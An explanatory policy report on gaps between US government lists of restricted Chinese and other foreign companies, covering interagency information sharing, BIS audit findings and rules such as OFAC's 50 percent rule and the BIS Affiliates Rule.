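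American funds can still buy shares in companies on the 1260H list. In the winter before the listing, a JPMorgan mutual fund bought nearly seven million Alibaba shares and Ark Invest bought more than 430,000 of Baidu's, according to NTD. The same purchases would be legal today. In *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expects the ban on direct Pentagon contracts to have a limited immediate effect, given the kinds of company now on the list. BYD, for example, does not sell its cars in the United States because of tariffs and a rule against Chinese-connected vehicles, as The Wire China (2026) reported.

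### Two memory makers

CXMT and YMTC are China's leading makers of the two main kinds of memory chip, and the Defense Department has treated them alike. It dropped both from the withdrawn February 2026 version of its list, then kept both in the June version. It says both are affiliated with the industry ministry and linked to the state-assets commission, and it describes the link as indirect ownership for YMTC and indirect affiliation for CXMT.

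The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 because it saw a significant risk that the company would pass items on to other listed parties, according to the client alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. That reason does not depend on who owns YMTC. The Defense Department listed YMTC for a separate reason, which does not depend on where the company's goods go.

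An interagency committee approved CXMT for the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce had still not published the listing in mid-June 2026, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). An American firm that needs a license to sell YMTC a simple component may therefore be able to sell the same component to CXMT without one, although countrywide controls on chipmaking technology apply to both. Lack of information cannot explain the missing listing, because Commerce chairs the committee and Defense, which had CXMT on its own list, has a vote on it.

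The listings of CXMT and YMTC don't stop private American firms from buying their chips. Wccftech's *CXMT, YMTC Removed From Pentagon List, Opening Door for Chinese DRAM Adoption* reported in February that large PC makers were in talks with both about supply. In *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, an essay for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, Lowe writes that Apple has been looking at YMTC's storage chips during the current shortage. He doubts that Apple could build YMTC into its supply chain without sharing technical information, which would be an export that needs a license. Lowe also writes that YMTC has avoided the Pentagon's list, but Defense named the company in June.

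### Purposes, penalties and evidence

Some gaps arise because the lists have different purposes. An agency that can impose only a severe penalty will use it on fewer companies. Goujon and colleagues estimated that full blocking sanctions on Huawei, SMIC, Hikvision and the camera maker Dahua would put at risk at least $40.2 billion of the companies' revenue from outside China, and they expected foreign governments to resent the move. Restrictions can also cost Americans money. In May 2024 the FCC chair told Congress that the commission was still $3 billion short of what it needed to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from US networks. These figures help explain why Huawei could be on six lists but not the SDN List.

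An agency sometimes leaves a company off one of its lists because the company is on another. BIS has a policy of not keeping the same party on both the Unverified List and the Entity List, and in the rule that added YMTC to the Entity List, it removed an entity from the Unverified List for that reason. A count that treated every absence as an oversight would wrongly include such cases.

Some companies are also on only one list because the lists require different evidence. The Entity List standard requires specific facts about a company's activities or the risk of them, while the Pentagon's can rest on affiliation. Scott Kennedy, who studies Chinese business at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), complained to The Wire China that the June notice contains no explanation of what "affiliated" means. "Not a lot of effort was put into developing this list," he said. The brevity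 of entries such as Alibaba's supports part of his criticism.

An agency may hold evidence about a company that it does not publish. In November 2025 the White House accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military find weaknesses in US networks, according to *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Such conduct, if proved, would bear directly on the Entity List test, but the Defense Department did not include it among its published grounds. It may have held the evidence back as classified or judged that affiliation was easier to defend. Company records raise a similar problem. Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, as Qazinform reported. The public listing came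 18 months after the request. However, there is little direct evidence that secrecy alone has kept any particular company off a list.

Staff time matters too, though it is hard to separate from priorities. Goujon and colleagues attribute part of the difference in rigor between agencies to the resources each has for researching both companies and the side effects of listing them. They say the MEU List languished while BIS concentrated on the Entity List. Staff also have to update existing entries. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, and had to revise the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company took new names, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. Any other list that included Tenco would have needed the same revisions.

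A staff shortage is a weaker explanation for Treasury's inaction on Chinese military companies, because OFAC had the capacity to list companies and used it elsewhere, chiefly on Russia. In 2024, it made more than 3,000 new listings across its programs but none on the NS-CMIC List.

### Trade talks and the Entity List freeze

The clearest recent cause of mismatch is diplomatic. BIS added 82 entities to the Entity List in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, but none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Reuters reported that more than 100 companies the government had flagged as security risks were awaiting publication on the list, including CXMT and the AI developer DeepSeek. At least 75 of them worked in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models, according to one source. Others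 had supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland. Dozens more companies that officials had identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities also remained off the list.

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. The sources' account fits the publication record and points to a weakness in the procedure, which is that a name approved by the committee has no effect until BIS publishes it.

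The seven companies that BIS added in November 2026, including Megaspeed, were all outside China. This is what one would expect if the freeze on adding Chinese names had continued, but it does not prove that the freeze did.

Defense, by contrast, expanded its list in June, a few weeks after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Diplomacy may have delayed that list too. FDD says that the administration pulled the February version ahead of the summit, whereas a Defense spokesperson said that the department took it down to review it for updates, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. But the law requires Defense to publish its list every year, while BIS has no comparable duty to add names. Defense's list also does less immediate damage to the companies on it than BIS's does. Kennedy told The Wire China that the update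 was a way to address economic security without upsetting the wider relationship with China.

China still responded to the update. Two weeks later it announced two measures that restricted dozens of US companies (Squire Patton Boggs, *Dueling lists*, 2026). If China did that over a list with few immediate penalties, Commerce had some reason to expect stronger retaliation for publishing 100 Entity List names at once. Beijing had also retaliated against the Affiliates Rule, now on hold, which CSIS estimated would have extended controls to 20,000 companies in China.

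Members of Congress also press Defense to list particular companies. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, urged it in 2024 to list the display makers BOE and Tianma. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee endorsed an amendment that would have required Defense to decide on both, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Backs Expanding Pentagon's 1260H List*. Defense added them in June 2026 but left out DeepSeek, which lawmakers had also asked it to list. Commerce had not published the End-User Review Committee's decision on DeepSeek either, so the company was on neither list, although a senior State Department official had accused it of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations.

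### What the lawsuits show about copying names

In 2020, the first Trump administration introduced an investment ban that took its names from a Pentagon list. It barred Americans from trading the securities of companies that the Defense Department had listed under Section 1237. The phone maker Xiaomi challenged its designation, and in May 2021 a court overturned it, calling the process "deeply flawed". The Pentagon's file on Xiaomi was weak and Treasury had no separate file to support the investment ban, so the ban on Xiaomi ended with the designation. Weeks later, President Biden's order replaced the arrangement with the NS-CMIC List and had Treasury choose the names.

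Later challenges under Section 1260H have gone differently. The lidar maker Hesai sued after Defense listed it, and in August 2024, less than eight months after the listing, news reports said that Defense was removing it. Goujon and colleagues thought the department might have doubted that its evidence would survive in court. Defense later relisted Hesai, and the June 2026 notice gives several grounds, including a direct affiliation with the industry ministry, an indirect one with the army, and a "Little Giant" title. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, which makes chipmaking tools, filed a similar suit in 2024. It is neither on the June 2026 list nor among the names that Defense removed from the January 2025 version, so the department must have dropped it before January 2025.

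Despite these reversals, WilmerHale notes that Defense has so far successfully defended its use of Section 1260H in court, under a standard of review that generally defers to agencies. A company may therefore have a better chance of leaving the list by persuading the department than by going to court.

More suits have followed the 2026 update. Alibaba sued in June. CXMT sued in August, arguing that it designs and sells its memory chips for civilian and commercial use, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation* (2026). Alibaba won an injunction in October, but it left the designation in place, so it is little guide to the strength of Defense's evidence.

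The June notice gives a reason for listing each company, which DLA Piper points out that earlier lists did not, except for the withdrawn February version. The reasons make a listing easier to challenge and easier for another agency to assess, but copying it would still be risky. If Treasury or BIS listed Alibaba based on the notice alone, the government's lawyers would have to defend the listing in court under a legal test that Defense never had to apply.

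### Whether the gaps are loopholes

In the 2024 House debate on the Sanctions Lists Harmonization Act, Representative Gregory Meeks called it "entirely appropriate" for departments to run separate lists with separate penalties. He still supported the bill because he thought one department should know what another has done. Representative Michael Waltz, the bill's author, argued that foreign adversaries could exploit gaps between the lists. In the Congressional Record, he gives the example of a company that Commerce denies an export license but Treasury still allows to do business with banks.

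Waltz's example is not a loophole by itself. A company that would misuse an American machine tool is not necessarily dangerous when it pays for soybeans through a New York bank, and a rule blocking that payment would need its own justification. His argument is stronger when the money supports the activity that led to the listing. Gallagher and Garamendi raised such a case in *Letter to Janet Yellen, Secretary of the Treasury* when they asked why the train maker CRRC was on the Pentagon's list but not on Treasury's. In July 2026, Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider limiting listed companies' access to American capital markets. FDD warns that investors and Beijing will "read restraint as permission" if nothing follows a Pentagon listing. It also wants Commerce to investigate whether the robot maker Unitree belongs on the Entity List, citing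 Unitree's disclosure that it had received money from sources connected to the Chinese military.

CRRC may be absent from Treasury's list for a simple legal reason. Treasury's test concerns defense and surveillance technology, and Defense's finding of indirect state ownership does not show that a train maker meets it. Meeks's position fits CRRC well but fits CXMT badly, because the committee that applies the Entity List test had already voted to add CXMT. CXMT was still not listed because of a decision not to publish the addition, which the lists' different purposes do not justify.

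Closing every gap at once would also have a smaller financial effect in some respects, and a larger one in others, than the number of names suggests. Goujon and colleagues estimated in 2024 that expanding the NS-CMIC List from 68 names to 927 would raise the combined market value of the companies on it from about $682 billion to $970 billion, since many of the added names have no traded shares. Actively managed funds had little exposure, but index funds that track Chinese shares broadly could have had up to 8 percent of their holdings affected. The estimate predates the Defense Department's listing of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

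## How agencies share information about listed parties now

Federal law requires officials to share evidence about export violations with one another, but it does not require them to share decisions to list a company. The rule is in 50 U.S.C. 4820, *Enforcement*, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An official involved in export controls who obtains information "relevant to the enforcement" of those controls, including information about investigations, "shall furnish" it to each appropriate agency with enforcement responsibilities. The requirement does not cover data that census law protects or information that would expose intelligence or law enforcement sources and methods if shared.

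The section also makes the President responsible for ensuring that the enforcement agencies exchange the licensing and enforcement information they need and consult one another regularly. The law allows them to share this information case by case with agencies that lack export enforcement powers, but does not require it. OFAC probably belongs to the latter group because it enforces sanctions under other laws, and the Pentagon office that prepares the Section 1260H List probably does too.

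If a Defense official learned that Alibaba had passed a controlled American chip to the Chinese army, the official would have to tell Commerce, unless doing so would expose a source. The official would probably not have to report the finding that Alibaba is affiliated with a Chinese ministry, because an affiliation does not violate export rules. The duty is also mainly to send information to export enforcement officials. If a BIS officer visiting a Chinese factory found that it made surveillance equipment, which is a ground for Treasury's investment ban, the law would allow BIS to tell Treasury but not require it to.

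Representative Waltz overlooked the section 4820 duty to furnish enforcement information when he presented his harmonization bill in September 2024. He told the House that agencies were "not required to communicate with each other when foreign entities are added" to their lists, according to the Congressional Record. He was nearly right about listings, since section 4820 does not mention lists. But some of the evidence behind a listing is enforcement information that officials must furnish, and several listing procedures involve other departments before the decision. His broader complaint, "We don't even coordinate within our own government", was too strong.

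Agencies publish most listings, so other departments can see the names the same day. The evidence behind a listing is harder to get, but agencies share parts of it through several channels.

| Channel | What goes in | Who receives it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| License review | Export applications and BIS reports on foreign buyers | State, Defense and Energy; other departments by referral | Recommendations on each application, and license conditions |
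| Export Enforcement Coordination Center | Leads and intelligence on suspected violations | Enforcement, licensing and intelligence agencies | Coordinated investigations and settled disputes over cases |
| Disruptive Technology Strike Force | Intelligence and data on attempts to acquire advanced technology | Justice, BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations | Prosecutions, denial orders, some new listings |
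| Joint alerts to banks | Warning signs from BIS and Treasury, then banks' reports on suspicious payments | Treasury's financial-crimes unit and BIS | Investigations, seizures, names of suspect parties |
| Shipping data and end-use checks | Export filings, license records, inspection reports | BIS analysts and agents | Watch-list entries, investigations, nominations to the Unverified List |
| Joint compliance notes | The agencies' common advice on the rules and on evasion | Companies | Better screening by exporters and banks |

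### License applications

License files can show which American goods a foreign company has tried to obtain, from whom and for what declared purpose. Under Section 4820, the Commerce Secretary may release license applications, licenses, BIS's decisions on them and evidence from investigations to the public only after finding that doing so is in the national interest. BIS must give Congress this information if the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it, but the committee may not disclose confidential submissions unless its full membership decides that withholding them would harm the national interest.

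These confidentiality rules do not prevent BIS from showing a file to another department. President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 lets State, Defense and Energy review any application, and lets Commerce refer applications to other departments. It also directs all departments to respond promptly when another asks about past applications. An OFAC investigator building a case against a Chinese company could therefore ask what exporters had applied to send it. But the investigator would have to think to ask, and Commerce could respond promptly without providing the records.

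Even the three departments with a right to review export license applications do not see all of BIS's information on foreign buyers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed the departments' officials and traced the computer systems they use. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, and the other departments review them in a classified one that the Defense Department runs. BIS keeps its own assessments of foreign buyers, called Bona Fides Information Reports, on a separate classified website. Few Defense and Energy staff have access to the website, and requesting more access takes time. BIS does not upload the reports to the system that reviewers use, so Energy officials may not know that a report on a buyer exists. Such a report could be the most useful document for a department deciding whether to propose a listing.

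Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application in order to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS gives all the parties more information. This workaround takes staff time on both sides and delays the exporter's answer.

The departments also disagreed about license conditions, which can limit what a buyer may do with an item. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on in the dispute process. The officials learned of the removals only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven, in three cases because the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given and in two because they concerned items or uses outside the application. It said it had imposed conditions on the other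 two. A department that does not know a condition has been removed may rely on a safeguard that no longer exists, though BIS's reasons may have been sound, and seven licenses is very few compared with the 37,943 applications it processed in 2023.

GAO recommended that Commerce give reviewers access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, agree with them on written guidance about conditions, and draw up a long-term staffing plan. Commerce agreed to all four. In December 2025 it told GAO it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four as open.

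Offices within a single department may also fail to share information. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO recommended that the State Department office that controls arms exports share relevant entries from its internal watch list with the State bureau that reviews Commerce's license applications. GAO also recommended that State consider its other bureaus' views when deciding which applications to review, and that recommendation was still open in April 2026.

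### The Export Enforcement Coordination Center

The Justice Department, BIS and the Department of Homeland Security can all investigate the same illegal export. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) described this arrangement as inherently complex. President Obama's Executive Order 13558 of November 2010 created a center to coordinate the agencies. The center opened in March 2012, according to ICE's *New federal interagency enforcement center opens*.

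Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), runs the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. The deputy directors come from Commerce's export enforcement office and the FBI, and the Director of National Intelligence appoints a liaison, according to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations*. ICE counts 24 agencies with representatives there, including some from Treasury, State and Defense. ICE's *Export Enforcement Coordination Center* (2025) puts the number of partner agencies at 25.

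If BIS and HSI agents are both looking into the same freight forwarder, they can find this out through the center and agree on who does what. Each agency keeps its own power to investigate. The center also passes information between intelligence agencies and investigators, and connects investigators with the officials who decide on licenses. The order requires Homeland Security to track export enforcement statistics across the government. None of the center's functions involves listing parties. A Treasury representative might learn there that BIS is investigating a company, but the order does not require anyone to tell OFAC's designation staff or to consider a sanction.

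The center depends on HSI, which has recently had other priorities. The Homeland Security inspector general found that HSI's hours on immigration enforcement rose by more than 1.7 million, or over 800 percent, in fiscal year 2025, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Fentanyl Investigations and Seizures Dropped During Trump Immigration Crackdown, Watchdog Says* (2026). HSI's hours on fentanyl cases fell by about 31 percent, and it opened 24 percent fewer of them. These figures do not cover export cases or the center's staffing, so they give reason only to suspect that export work lost agents too. In March 2025, in the first half of that fiscal year, BIS and HSI signed an agreement to expand their partnership, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Export Control Crackdown*.

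A president could close the center by revoking the order. U.S. Congress' *Senate Bill SB1490* (2025) would write the center into law, along with a fund for enforcing sanctions on Russia. Senators Joni Ernst and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in April 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### The strike force on disruptive technology

The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to stop foreign adversaries from acquiring advanced American technology. In the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said it would use "real-time intelligence and 21st century data analytics". Justice's National Security Division and BIS led it, and the FBI and HSI took part. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control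 Enforcement and Prosecution Is Aim of New Strike Force*, it worked through US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, including San Jose, Houston and New York. That put prosecutors and BIS agents on the same cases from an early stage.

The strike force's record is the clearest example of one investigation leading to listings by two agencies. Before the Biden administration ended, Monaco said that the strike force's work had led to additions to both the Entity List and the SDN List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands* also reports denial orders against 29 businesses, including freight forwarders and defense companies. Monaco's statement does not show how many parties ended up on both lists, or whether Treasury and Commerce listed the same ones.

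It is unclear whether the strike force still operates under that name. In mid-2025 BIS told GAO that it was still one of the bureau's enforcement initiatives. The New York Law Journal's *In the 'Strike Zone'*, published around the same time, described agencies from Justice, Commerce, Treasury and Defense as partners in it and predicted that the Trump administration would keep pursuing export control cases.

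The agencies still work together. In March 2026 Manfred Gruber, the sales director of an Italian arms wholesaler, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to violate export controls. American manufacturers had Commerce licenses to send ammunition to the wholesaler on condition that it stayed in Italy. Gruber sent over $540,000 worth to Kyrgyzstan, and most of it went on to Russia. In a release carried by EIN Presswire as *Arms Dealer Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Export American-Made Ammunition*, the Justice Department credited the FBI and Commerce with uncovering the scheme. The breach of a condition in Commerce's licenses became part of Justice's case, which also explains why reviewers care about such conditions.

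### Bank reports and joint advice

BIS has information about exports and Treasury about payments. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, BIS and Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued a joint alert to help banks spot payments for goods that Russia's military might want. The alert listed those goods and the warning signs to look for. If a bank noticed, for example, a new trading company in a third country paying for such goods, it would file a report with FinCEN that BIS could use.

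The agencies later analyzed the reports they had received. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report*, BIS used the reports to learn about the financial networks of front companies, open new investigations, strengthen existing ones, and detain or seize shipments. It also used them to identify parties in Russia and third countries acting against US national security and foreign policy interests, which is close to the wording of the Entity List test. Payment data that reached the government through Treasury thus helped BIS find candidates for its own measures. However, BIS and FinCEN were judging their own program, and the results concern Russia, where banks were already on high alert. Banks would probably find it harder to pick out a Chinese buyer with ordinary commercial business.

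Commerce, Treasury and Justice also publish joint notes for companies, often called "tri-seal" notes because they carry the three departments' seals. One from March 2023 warned about middlemen who help buyers evade sanctions and export controls on Russia. The departments have to agree on the advice in these notes, but writing them doesn't involve sharing evidence about particular parties with each other.

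### Shipping records and inspections abroad

BIS produces much of the information that other agencies might want by studying shipping records and sending officers to check whether foreign buyers have the goods and are using them as declared. The Commerce Department's inspector general published two audits of this work in 2026, and both found that the results often did not reach even BIS's own lists.

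The May audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covered exports that might be diverted to Russia and Belarus. BIS's specialists choose which shipments to check by searching millions of records, largely by hand and in spreadsheets. The bureau's case system cannot merge data from different sources. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export systems, so more experienced colleagues give them the data in a spreadsheet. One specialist searched records up to 12 months old, while another searched records up to five years old.

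For fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the auditors counted 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 38 of them unfavorable, meaning it had signs of a violation, and 94 unverified, meaning the officer could not complete the check. BIS's rules require specialists to put the parties to an unverified check on an internal watch list, which flags them for extra screening when they appear in a license application. Specialists did this on time in 26 of the 94 cases, took more than a year in 23, and never did it in 15. The longest delay was 706 days. They made 19 of the entries only after the auditors asked.

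Nominating a party to the public Unverified List is optional, and BIS added parties from none of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal year 2022 and from 8 of the 65 in 2023. For 19 checks, specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated someone but had not. One involved a company that ignored the check request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving the goods. A US official looked for the company and could not find it, and the officer recommended it for the list. An exporter or Treasury analyst who looked up the company would have found no warning from this check.

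The records behind the checks were also incomplete. Of 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. When asked, specialists supplied more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's trip report. A department could not cite those seven checks as evidence for a listing.

The inspector general made six recommendations, and BIS agreed with four. The auditors regard a fifth as implemented and have asked BIS to reconsider the sixth. BIS's response may not fix the problems. After a similar audit in 2020, it agreed to write standard procedures, but its guides covered only how to enter data.

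The second audit, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), appeared in June and covered China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 checks on goods already shipped there between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It approved 174 of them in 2024, about one for every 10,000 of that year's nearly 1.8 million exports. The auditors found 99 of the 642 still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which involved about $1.75 million in goods. BIS had not closed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year.

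Because nobody had closed the files, BIS had not added the Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list or opened preliminary investigations in five cases that needed them. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the case system cannot alert them to overdue work. BIS then added the missing parties or opened investigations. It also agreed with the audit's two recommendations, for routine monitoring by supervisors and regular reports to the head of export enforcement. The published audit gives the value of the goods in the 23 missed checks, but the inspector general redacted what they were because BIS had asked for sensitive information to be removed.

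Both audits describe failures inside BIS that came before any sharing with Treasury or Defense. A rule requiring BIS to notify other agencies of its listings would not have helped with a Hong Kong company that BIS never listed.

### Staff and the final decision

BIS's workload has grown faster than the staff who handle licenses and listings. GAO found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but more than half of the increase went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in US communications networks. The part of BIS that reviews licenses gained only one position, rising from 217 to 218. Between 2013 and 2023, license applications to BIS rose by 53 percent, and yearly additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. Inside Trade's *Senate panel report* describes a study by the majority staff of the Senate's investigations subcommittee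 that blamed BIS for not using all its powers and Congress for not giving it enough money.

By September 2024, agencies had committed about $164 million in emergency Ukraine funds to work on Russia sanctions and export controls, according to a 2025 GAO review. One State Department bureau used its share to hire people to identify sanctions targets. GAO found that two State bureaus had not assessed what would happen to this work when the funding expired in September 2025.

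BIS has also lost experienced staff. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites former officials who told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees, including chip and enforcement specialists, had left in 18 months. It also cites a report in The Atlantic that Commerce had assigned BIS agents to guard Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time from a force of fewer than 200. Commerce acknowledged the assignments, attributed them to threats against Lutnick, and said it had increased the number of agents. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a particular case. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more enforcement agents.

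More staff and better systems would not settle every disagreement about what to do with shared information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had all supported putting Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, on the Entity List. "But Commerce has the pen," he said. The four agencies knew enough about the company to take a position, but the listing still depended on Commerce, which publishes the list. Commerce announced the listing on November 23, 2026, three days after its inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

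## Rules that carry one agency's listing into another agency's controls

When one department tells another about a listing, the second department still has to decide whether to act on it, which can take a long time, as it did in Megaspeed's case. Under a few rules, once one agency lists a party, another agency's restrictions apply to it automatically, without a new evidence file or committee vote. Some rules also extend restrictions to companies that a listed party owns, even if those companies aren't on any list themselves.

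| Trigger | Automatic effect | Who made the rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC blocks a party under one of 14 sanctions programs | Sellers need a BIS license to send it anything subject to the EAR | BIS | In force |
| Blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of a company | The company is blocked too | OFAC | In force |
| Parties on BIS's two main lists, or blocked under the 14 programs, together own at least 50 percent of a foreign company | The owners' export restrictions apply to the company | BIS (the Affiliates Rule) | On hold through January 10, 2027 |
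| The Defense Department puts a company on the Section 1260H List | The Pentagon may not contract with it | Congress | In force since June 30, 2026 |
| The Defense Department puts a company on the Section 1260H List | No executive agency may buy its biotechnology | Congress (the BIOSECURE Act) | Not yet in effect |

### The 2024 rule on parties under Treasury sanctions

Until March 2024, the effect of an OFAC listing on exports depended on the sanctions program behind it. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations End-User Controls* (2024) describes four levels of treatment. Exporters needed a license to send anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations to parties blocked under three programs, two on terrorism and one on weapons of mass destruction. For seven programs on Russia and Belarus, they needed one only for "luxury goods". For two narcotics programs, BIS barred the use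 of license exceptions for firearms and related items. It imposed no controls on parties blocked under the remaining two, which concern the illicit drug trade and transnational criminal organizations.

BIS then applied the strictest level of control to all fourteen programs. Since March 21, 2024, sellers have needed a license for any item subject to the EAR if a party blocked under one of these programs is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. License exceptions are generally unavailable, and BIS presumes it will deny applications. These controls apply as soon as OFAC adds a name, without a vote of the End-User Review Committee (ERC).

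BIS called the rule a "backstop" because Treasury's powers over foreign sales have gaps. Suppose a Turkish distributor buys American-made pumps, resells them to a blocked Russian company and takes payment in lira at a local bank. The sale involves no American person or bank, so OFAC's prohibition generally does not cover it. But the pumps are still subject to the EAR, so the rule requires the distributor to get a BIS license. OFAC could also sanction the distributor for supporting a blocked party, but that would take a separate designation. BIS gave another gap as "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national.

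If OFAC has authorized a sale, or its regulations exempt the sale, the exporter does not normally need a BIS license as well. OFAC also issues general licenses, which are standing permissions for whole classes of transactions. If a foreign reseller's sale is outside OFAC's jurisdiction but would have met the terms of a general license, the reseller does not have to apply to BIS. If the blocked party is also on the Entity List, however, the terms of its entry take precedence, and the seller needs BIS's authorization even if OFAC has approved the sale. An ERC vote to add a party to the Entity List can therefore change what sellers need, even if the 2024 rule already covers that party.

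Many parties on the SDN List remain outside the rule because OFAC blocked them under other programs, such as Global Magnitsky, which covers human rights abuse and corruption, or the program on cyberattacks. If OFAC blocked a Chinese company under its main Russia order for supplying drone parts, BIS's controls would apply at once. If OFAC blocked the same company only for hacking American networks, a reseller in Dubai would face no new export control until the ERC listed the company or BIS extended the rule.

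BIS also stopped covering parties designated under two orders on Iraq. Most were dead or defunct, and they stayed on the SDN List mainly so that their assets would remain frozen. The rule also does not cover companies on Treasury's investment-only list of Chinese military companies, because OFAC has not blocked their property.

The two agencies thus still exercise judgment, but over whole programs instead of individual names. BIS said it would keep coordinating with OFAC and would add controls for other programs where those controls would be effective. In BIS's *Commerce Rule Advances U.S. National Security by Enhancing Coordination* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule built on "already strong coordination" with Treasury.

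Lawyers called the change "dramatic", according to WorldECR's *BIS rule adding end-user controls to sanctioned persons is ‘a force-multiplier’*, but BIS expected only 20 more license applications a year. Both assessments may be right, because American sellers already needed OFAC's permission and foreign sellers have little reason to apply for a license that BIS presumes it will deny.

### How Treasury's 50 percent rule works

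OFAC treats any company that is at least half owned by blocked persons as blocked itself, even if it is not on the SDN List, because blocking a company achieves little if it can trade through a subsidiary. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), the stakes of several blocked persons are added together. If one blocked person owns 30 percent of a trading company and another owns 25 percent, an American bank must freeze the company's account because their combined stake is 55 percent.

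OFAC's 50 percent rule is based on ownership, and control alone usually does not trigger it. If a blocked person owns 40 percent of a company and chooses its directors, the rule does not cover the company, although OFAC urges caution in dealing with it and may designate it later. In some OFAC programs, such as the one on Cuba, control can be enough.

BIS did not adopt this rule for its own lists, or even for the blocked parties that its 2024 rule covered. After issuing the 2024 rule, it told exporters that its controls did not extend to "legally distinct" companies. A wholly owned subsidiary of a blocked Russian group was therefore blocked under Treasury's rules but not covered by the BIS backstop, even though the backstop was meant to support Treasury's sanctions.

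### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS adopted the 50 percent test for the Entity List, the Military End User (MEU) List and parties blocked under the fourteen programs. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the rule, listed companies could set up new companies to deceive exporters, and BIS was spending a lot of effort finding and listing those companies one by one. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that it was closing "a significant loophole".

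Consider an unlisted company in Singapore, Company C. Two companies on the Entity List own shares in it:

- Company A owns 30 percent. Its listing requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse.
- Company B owns 25 percent. Its listing requires a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, which covers more sensitive goods and technology, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

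Company A and Company B together own 55 percent of Company C, so Company C is subject to the Entity List restrictions. Company A's terms apply because they are stricter. The result would be the same if Company A owned 25 percent and Company B owned 30 percent.

If Company C owns half of Company D, the restrictions pass to Company D too. The listed companies' combined economic share of Company D is only 27.5 percent (55 percent of 50 percent), but BIS treats Company C as if it were listed when applying the test to Company D. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade blog, compares the test to a light switch. If Company B sold enough shares to bring the listed companies' combined stake in Company C down to 49 percent, neither Company C nor Company D would meet the ownership test, though exporters would still have to treat the remaining stakes as a warning sign.

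BIS's version is stricter than Treasury's in some respects. It adds together stakes held by parties on different lists, whereas OFAC generally combines only sanctions of the same type. In Cleary Trade Watch's example, a party on the MEU List owns 45 percent of a company and a party on the Entity List owns 10 percent, and the 10 percent stake subjects the company to the full Entity List restrictions. Unlike Treasury's rule, BIS's could also restrict some foreign-made goods that ordinary American export rules do not cover, if the 10 percent owner were one of certain Huawei companies.

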